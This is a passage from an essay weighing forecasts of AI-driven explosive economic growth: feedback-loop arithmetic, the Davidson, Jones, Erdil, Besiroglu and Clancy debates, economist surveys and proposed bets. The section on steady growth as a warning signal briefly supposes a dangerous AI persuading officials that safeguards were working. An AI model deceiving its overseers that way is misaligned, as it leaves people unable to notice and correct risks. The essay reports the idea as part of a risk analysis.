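Researchers disagree about whether the rate has risen again since then. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam sees no sign of a rise. It also quotes a METR report which found that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR guessed that AI's contribution explained about 80% of the acceleration.

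This is the most direct evidence so far that the loop has sped up AI progress. But it covers only one company, and METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index and other data that outsiders can't check. Todd's earlier review of several indicators, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

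METR's finding is compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, because even a weak loop can speed up AI development considerably without causing an explosion. If the loop has 60% of the required strength, as the figure of 9% per point implies, each gain in software leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large as the first, then a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on. Together these gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times the first. Progress therefore eventually becomes 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, and stays at that rate as long as people and chips keep increasing at the same pace. At 20% of the required strength, progress becomes only 1.25 times as fast.

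The lack of a clear acceleration in public data is also weak evidence about the next few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows hundreds of times faster. If AI did 1% of all research and its contribution grew tenfold each year, total research would rise by 9% in the first year, by 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. The acceleration would be hard to see until shortly before it became very large. But this example assumes that AI's work adds to people's work, and weak links would make the increase much smaller.

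According to Noahpinion's summary, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become good at AI research as suddenly as it became good at mathematics, because computers can check the answers in both. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. This is plausible for reasoning and coding. But AI researchers, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for models to train, and one who does 50 times as much thinking in a week still has to share the same chips with everyone else.

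On the other side, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This doesn't rule out an explosion, since progress in Forethought's example accelerates even as ideas get harder to find.

### From better AI to a larger economy

Even if AI progress is accelerating, economic growth may not be. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI tends to learn fastest when a computer can check its answers, as in programming, mathematics and much of algorithm design. Skill in these fields might be enough to keep the research loop going even if AI remained much worse at nursing, negotiating or managing a building site.

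In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* describes recent productivity growth as fairly strong but unremarkable, even though AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

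The AI industry also has a smaller economic loop of its own. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help build better models. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. This loop can speed up AI development long before it visibly affects GDP.

But the industry can't keep growing this much faster than the rest of the economy. If spending on AI started at 1% of output and tripled every year while the economy grew by 3% a year, it would reach about 25% of output after three years. Local opposition may slow the industry sooner. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster, the supply of chips will eventually have to grow more slowly, and AI progress will lose the source of more than half of its recent gains.

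## From the record to a forecast

A forecaster who relies on the historical record has to decide what AI most resembles. Growth should stay near its recent rate if AI resembles the computer, but accelerate if AI resembles the growing population of the centuries before 1880, which supplied both workers and inventors. The choice of comparison can change the forecast more than tenfold. Unless a forecaster used another definition, the probabilities below are for gross world product growing by at least 30% in some year before 2100.

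### Three starting estimates

The simplest forecast is that recent growth will persist. At 3% a year, the world economy would be about nine times its present size by 2100, and growth would never come near 30%.

But steady patterns sometimes break. One simple rule puts the chance of a break in the next T years at T/(t + T), where t is the number of years the pattern has lasted. Output per person in frontier economies has grown steadily for about 150 years, and 74 years remain until 2100, so the rule gives 74/224, or 33%. Most breaks would not be explosions. If half of them were upward, and one upward break in ten raised growth to 30% a year, the chance of explosive growth would be about 2%. Both fractions are illustrative, because nobody has data on how often such breaks happen.

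Another starting point is Christiano's view, from his exchange with Garfinkel about ancient growth, that acceleration happens more or less at random, with a significant probability each time world output doubles. He would now give stagnation more weight, because growth has not accelerated for decades. He did not put a number on that probability, but the long-run estimates Roodman uses allow a rough one. Between 10,000 BC and the 1960s, world output doubled about 12.4 times, while its growth rate doubled seven times, from 0.039% to 5.1%. On average, then, each doubling of output had a 56% chance of doubling the growth rate.

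Growth that starts at 3% has to double four times to pass 30%, going through 6%, 12% and 24% to 48%. Even if it doubled at every opportunity, this would take about 45 years. The table shows the chance that growth passes 30% by 2100, depending on which part of the record is used to estimate the odds.

| Evidence used | Chance that the growth rate doubles when output doubles | Chance of 30% growth by 2100 |
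|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to the 1960s | 56% | About 50% |
| 10,000 BC to 2024 | 45% | 33% |
| 1960 to 2024 only | 20% | 3% |
| Illustrative compromise | 30% | 11% |

The 20% comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the count, so no accelerations in three doublings becomes one in five. Leaving out 1960 to 2024 raises the estimate from 33% to about 50%, and relying on that period alone lowers it to 3%. Two centuries ago, leaving out such a short period would hardly have changed the result.

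Believing that growth jumped only once, during the industrial revolution, does not necessarily lower the estimated chance of another jump. One jump in about 15.5 doublings implies a 6% chance per doubling. At 3% growth, there would be slightly more than three doublings before 2100, which makes the chance of another jump about 19%. But a single event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The industrial revolution also took centuries to bring growth up to 3%, so a jump that began in 2080 might be far from complete by 2100.

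Economists who doubt an explosion more often compare AI with other major technologies, such as electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers. None of them raised world growth to 30%. If there have been 20 such technologies since 1800, an illustrative count, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 22, or about 5%. The result depends heavily on how finely we divide history into technologies, and with a list of 100 the chance falls to 1%. If we keep the list at 20 but count factory machinery as a success, because growth rose more than tenfold after it arrived, the chance is 2 in 22, or 9%.

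### Adding what AI might be able to do

The starting estimates of 2%, 11% and 5% use no information about AI itself. Much of the disagreement is about one possible fact, that AI will become able to do nearly all the work people do. We can include it with a short formula:

P = r · e + (1 − r) · s

P is the probability of explosive growth by 2100, and r is the probability that AI can replace nearly all labour early enough to matter. If it can, the probability of explosive growth is e; otherwise it is the starting estimate, s. In the table, e is one in three, which is roughly Davidson's figure, and the values of r are illustrative.

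| Starting estimate | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 60% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth persists (2%) | 5% | 11% | 21% | 30% |
| Rate of acceleration per doubling (11%) | 13% | 18% | 24% | 31% |
| All major technologies (5%) | 8% | 14% | 22% | 31% |

The middle row is probably a little too high, since it already allows for accelerations and AI is one possible cause of them. But the starting estimates matter less as r rises, and when r is 90% the results are almost the same.

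This does not settle the argument, because e is also in dispute. A sceptic could hold that AI which replaces all labour is just another major technology. Then e is also 5%, and the forecast stays at 5% however capable AI becomes. But to use past technology as an argument against an explosion, the sceptic has to explain why the comparison still holds when machines no longer need people to work beside them.

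### Davidson's forecast and an economist's doubts

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He got this figure by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that growth then becomes explosive.

The estimates Davidson used for when such AI would arrive varied widely. AI researchers in one survey gave full automation by 2080 an average chance of about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was framed. An estimate based on the computing power of the human brain gave about 70% for human-level AI by that year, and his own comparison with earlier developments gave about 15%. Multiplied by his one in three, these figures would put the chance of explosive growth between 5% and 23%. The estimates all date from 2021 or earlier, before AI systems began writing much of the code at the companies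 that build them.

Davidson accepts that he is partly claiming "this time is different", because research on AI would have to be far more productive than the average research of the past century. But he also expects a return to the pattern before 1880, when more output led to more labour. This second point depends on the evidence that growth accelerated in the distant past, which is weak for the period before about 1500.

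He also thinks it less than 50% likely that regulation, scarce materials, slow experiments or another bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, though he says he spent very little time on this question. The question deserves more time because the one-in-three estimate depends on it.

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, called 30% growth "very unlikely" but declined to give a probability. He had developed the weak-link argument with Charles Jones and Philippe Aghion. He objects to Davidson's argument that growth might rise tenfold again because it has already done so, from 0.3% to 3%. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. He argues that the record reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

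Davidson answered with an imaginary debate in 1600. Growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a cautious economist could have said this showed only that a rise of 0.3 points was possible, but would have been wrong about the next few centuries. Davidson also proposed using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes very low ancient rates. His reply makes it hard to dismiss 30% growth as absurd, but Benjamin Jones is right that we can't infer from the ratio how likely such growth is.

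At 30% growth a year, income per person would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Benjamin Jones doubts that any society could replace its equipment so quickly, or that aeroplane owners and pilots would let others make their assets and skills worthless. More machines would not always help either. Self-driving cars remove the need for a driver, but adding a million more of them would not shorten anyone's trip across town.

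Davidson replied that much of the rise would not need new inventions. Average income worldwide was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would take a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30%. Benjamin Jones pointed out that poor countries have failed to adopt existing technology for decades, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. He added that Davidson had not explained how AI would fix these problems.

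They also disagreed about what happens if AI makes half of all tasks infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones calculated that income would rise by 50%, and Davidson that it would rise fourfold. In the weak-link formula, the difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which is about 0.37 for the lower figure and 0.67 for the higher one. At 30% growth a year, income would rise by 50% in a year and a half and fourfold in about five years. Partial automation could therefore cause a short explosion if it came quickly, but could not sustain one. The two were closer by the end of the exchange. Benjamin Jones found a decade of such growth more plausible than a century, and Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely.

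### Accepting the objection for every technology but one

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take the comparison with past technologies more seriously than most people who expect an explosion. They call the argument "sound in general" and agree that a typical new technology is very unlikely to cause explosive growth. They write that even cheap fusion power would not cause it.

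They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because it would end the shortage of labour that electricity, cars and computers left in place. They therefore think the poor record of other technologies is not a further objection once the other objections have been answered.

Their case does not require ideas to become easier to find. Using the estimates of Bloom and colleagues for the American economy, they calculate that growth accelerates if doubling all machinery, including AI workers, would raise output by at least 60% with no new technology. Duplicating every factory and its workforce should raise output by 100%, if land and energy also doubled. This is compatible with the very weak feedback that Bloom and colleagues found in research alone, because in this model extra output funds more machines and AI workers as well as more research.

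Explosive growth could occur even without new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. In the model, with 20% of output going into investment, this requires that an AI that does one person's work cost no more than about $15,000 to build. That was also their rough estimate of the cost at 2023 prices, assuming that software became as efficient as the human brain. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as they assumed, which they consider possible, the cost is $150,000, and growth at those prices would probably not be explosive. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, which physical work would require.

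Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The chance that at least one of them prevents it can still be large. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all nine would be only 39%. If they all depended on the same unknown, such as how useful very high intelligence is, that chance could be as high as 90%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections overlap, and conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all work. They call estimates below 20% unreasonably low.

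They also used the historical record to estimate the risk of a new bottleneck. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the early agricultural era, with one major obstacle in that time, the slowdown in population growth. The rule applied above to the 150-year pattern then gives a 40% chance that another obstacle appears before growth rises tenfold. They lower this figure because land and energy seem plentiful enough for a large expansion. That seems reasonable for those two inputs, but their abundance is weak evidence against obstacles nobody has thought of, which the 40% was supposed to cover.

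The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises both forecasts for building the explosion into their assumptions. Once AI workers can produce more AI workers, a growth model almost inevitably produces explosive growth. The paper predicts that the return on research will fall as the number of researchers grows, and that AI will cause a dramatic but temporary speedup. This is a fair warning about applying today's estimates to a very different economy. The paper's argument that consumers could not absorb the output is less convincing, because owners could spend their income on more machines, which GDP counts as investment.

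### Why past automation did not do it

Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy had the clearest debate about the historical objection in spring 2023. In *The Great Inflection?*, they defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting for a decade or more. For output per person, that means about 20% a year, or about 90 years of normal growth in ten years. Assuming that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

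Clancy illustrated his position with a simple model. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gains 1% more workers a year. If ideas also become 1% harder to find each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, however long the automation continues. In this model, growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

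Besiroglu agreed about those two routes and thought AI would probably take one of them. Earlier machines automated small parts of production, and engineers had to redesign the work around each one. An AI that can learn almost anything could take over many tasks at once. Companies can also improve it by buying more computing power, whereas the supply of human ingenuity grows slowly. He argued that the reward for automating the last tasks would rise as everything else became cheap.

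Clancy replied that this had always been true, yet growth had not risen. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI too. Crops need time to grow, clinical trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and people may want human judges and teachers. In advertising and politics, rival AI systems might mostly cancel out each other's work.

Besiroglu answered that researchers with far more thinking power would find ways around many of these delays. They could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, or replace some drug trials with predictions from earlier data. Clancy found this speculative, and it is, but his list of bottlenecks is also a guess about how an unfamiliar economy would behave.

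The growth rate depends on how long automation takes as well as how far it goes. In one calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu, automating 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold if displaced workers can move to the remaining 10%. At 30% growth a year, that rise would take almost 18 years. If it took 50 years, growth would average less than 10% a year. When tasks are weak links, the last ones automated add the most to output, so even a steady pace of automation would produce slow growth followed by a surge.

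The table shows what each estimate of e implies, assuming a 60% chance that AI can replace labour in time and a 5% chance of an explosion if it can't. Both percentages are illustrative, and the forecasters did not all define explosive growth the same way.

| Forecaster | Chance of explosive growth if AI can replace labour | Resulting forecast for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clancy | 10–20% | 8–14% |
| Davidson | More than 33% | More than 22% |
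| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 50% | 32% |
| Besiroglu in the debate | 65% | 41% |

By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considered anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. Clancy's highest estimate was therefore close to the bottom of that range.

### What economists expect now

The newest survey, unlike the one Davidson relied on, asked directly about advanced AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with accurate track records and 401 members of the public. Respondents predicted annual US GDP growth in 2030 and 2050, overall and under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

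In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems "surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks". They shorten years of research to months or days, outperform every freelance software engineer and can control robots in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

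Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median growth forecast, accounting for all possibilities, was 2.5% a year, slightly above official forecasts of 1.7% to 2%. If the rapid scenario occurred, the median economist predicted growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, while the median AI expert predicted 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

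These numbers are far below 30%. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range ran from 1% to 7%, which leaves about a 10% chance of anything higher. Growth at the forecast 3.5% would still make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. But the United States last had a ten-year period with growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001, so most economists expect even very capable AI to raise growth only to a rate the country has had before.

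The survey is good evidence of what economists believe, but weaker evidence about AI, because they relied on the same historical record as everyone else. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Both points are versions of the comparison with all major technologies, so adding the survey to it would count the same evidence twice.

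The scenario also leaves some room for bottlenecks. AI that surpasses people at "most" tasks may still need them for the rest, and respondents could assume slow adoption. An economist could predict 3.5% growth in this scenario and much faster growth if machines did everything, so the results don't show what economists would expect from complete replacement.

### Steady growth as a warning signal

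The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has warned against relying on faster economic growth as an early sign that AI is becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. He argues that the point that concerns him most, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come years before growth speeds up.

He argues that the two events require different things. To raise the growth rate of the world economy, AI has to become cheap enough to replace millions of workers, and companies have to build factories, robots and power stations. A single system that costs $1 million a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might be enough to advise a political faction or plan a military campaign. A government might also keep its best systems secret instead of selling their services. And a dangerous system might only have to persuade officials that existing safeguards were working,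 which would hardly affect output.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of other continents, much of which happened before world growth rose noticeably. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. One reader objected that growth in the conquering countries was already unusually fast. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for such a long period, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example, though his main argument does not depend on it. The objection is also some reason to watch the leading economies instead of the world total.

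Steady growth may be only weak evidence that AI is not close to becoming dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is close, and expects growth to look normal 80% of the time if it is and 98% of the time if it isn't. Seeing normal growth should lower their estimate only to 17%. These numbers are illustrative, but the result is similar whenever growth usually lags behind the danger.

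Steady growth is weak evidence of slow AI progress. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from economic output to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, which mistakes an effect for its cause. By the same reasoning, Roodman's median date of 2047 for a growth explosion is a poor guide to when advanced AI will arrive.

Some developers plan for acceleration without forecasting it. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the technical safety of artificial general intelligence treats a self-accelerating loop in AI research as plausible. Such a loop could leave people very little time to notice and correct problems, so the paper prepares for AI to take on more of the safety work if necessary. Preparing can be worthwhile even if explosive growth is unlikely. At a probability of 5%, a precaution is worth taking if it would prevent a loss more than 20 times its cost, so people can agree to take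 it even if they disagree about how likely acceleration is.

### Bets and decisive observations

Few people have offered to bet on these disagreements. The Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted the review by Benjamin Jones has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines "or what they supposedly imply". Clancy and Besiroglu did not bet money, but Clancy proposed that they meet again once GDP per person has tripled. That would happen in about 2078 if growth stayed at 2% a year, or in 2029 if it had jumped to 20% when they spoke.

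Ordinary bets on a growth explosion work badly because someone who wins by predicting one gets paid when money may matter much less. The bet works better if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a sceptic pays $1,000 now, and the believer repays a larger sum in 20 years unless growth has reached 30%. At 5% interest, a sceptic who gives the explosion a 5% chance should want at least $2,800 back. A believer who gives it a 50% chance should be willing to promise up to $5,300. Any amount in between should suit both, if the sceptic trusts the believer to repay.

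The most useful number to watch is growth in output per person in a frontier economy such as the United States, because neither catch-up growth nor immigration can easily inflate it. A single good year is weak evidence of acceleration. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points, a ten-year average is still uncertain by about 0.6 points. It would therefore take roughly a decade to distinguish 3.5% growth from 2% with much confidence, but only a few years to recognise 10% growth.

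Growth figures are easier to interpret when we also know how much work people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If that rate rose to 10% or 20%, Clancy's main reason for expecting steady growth would disappear, even if output had not yet responded. If it stayed near 1.7%, both Clancy and Besiroglu would expect growth to continue at 2%, so another 20 years of it would not show which of them was right.

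The strongest evidence against an explosion would be an economy where AI could do almost every job as cheaply as a person, firms were free to use it, and growth still stayed below 5% a year for ten years. Supporters could then no longer attribute slow growth to a shortage of human labour. Sceptics would struggle to explain a frontier economy that grew by 10% a year for several years with no richer economy to catch up with, since no technology on their list has ever produced such growth.
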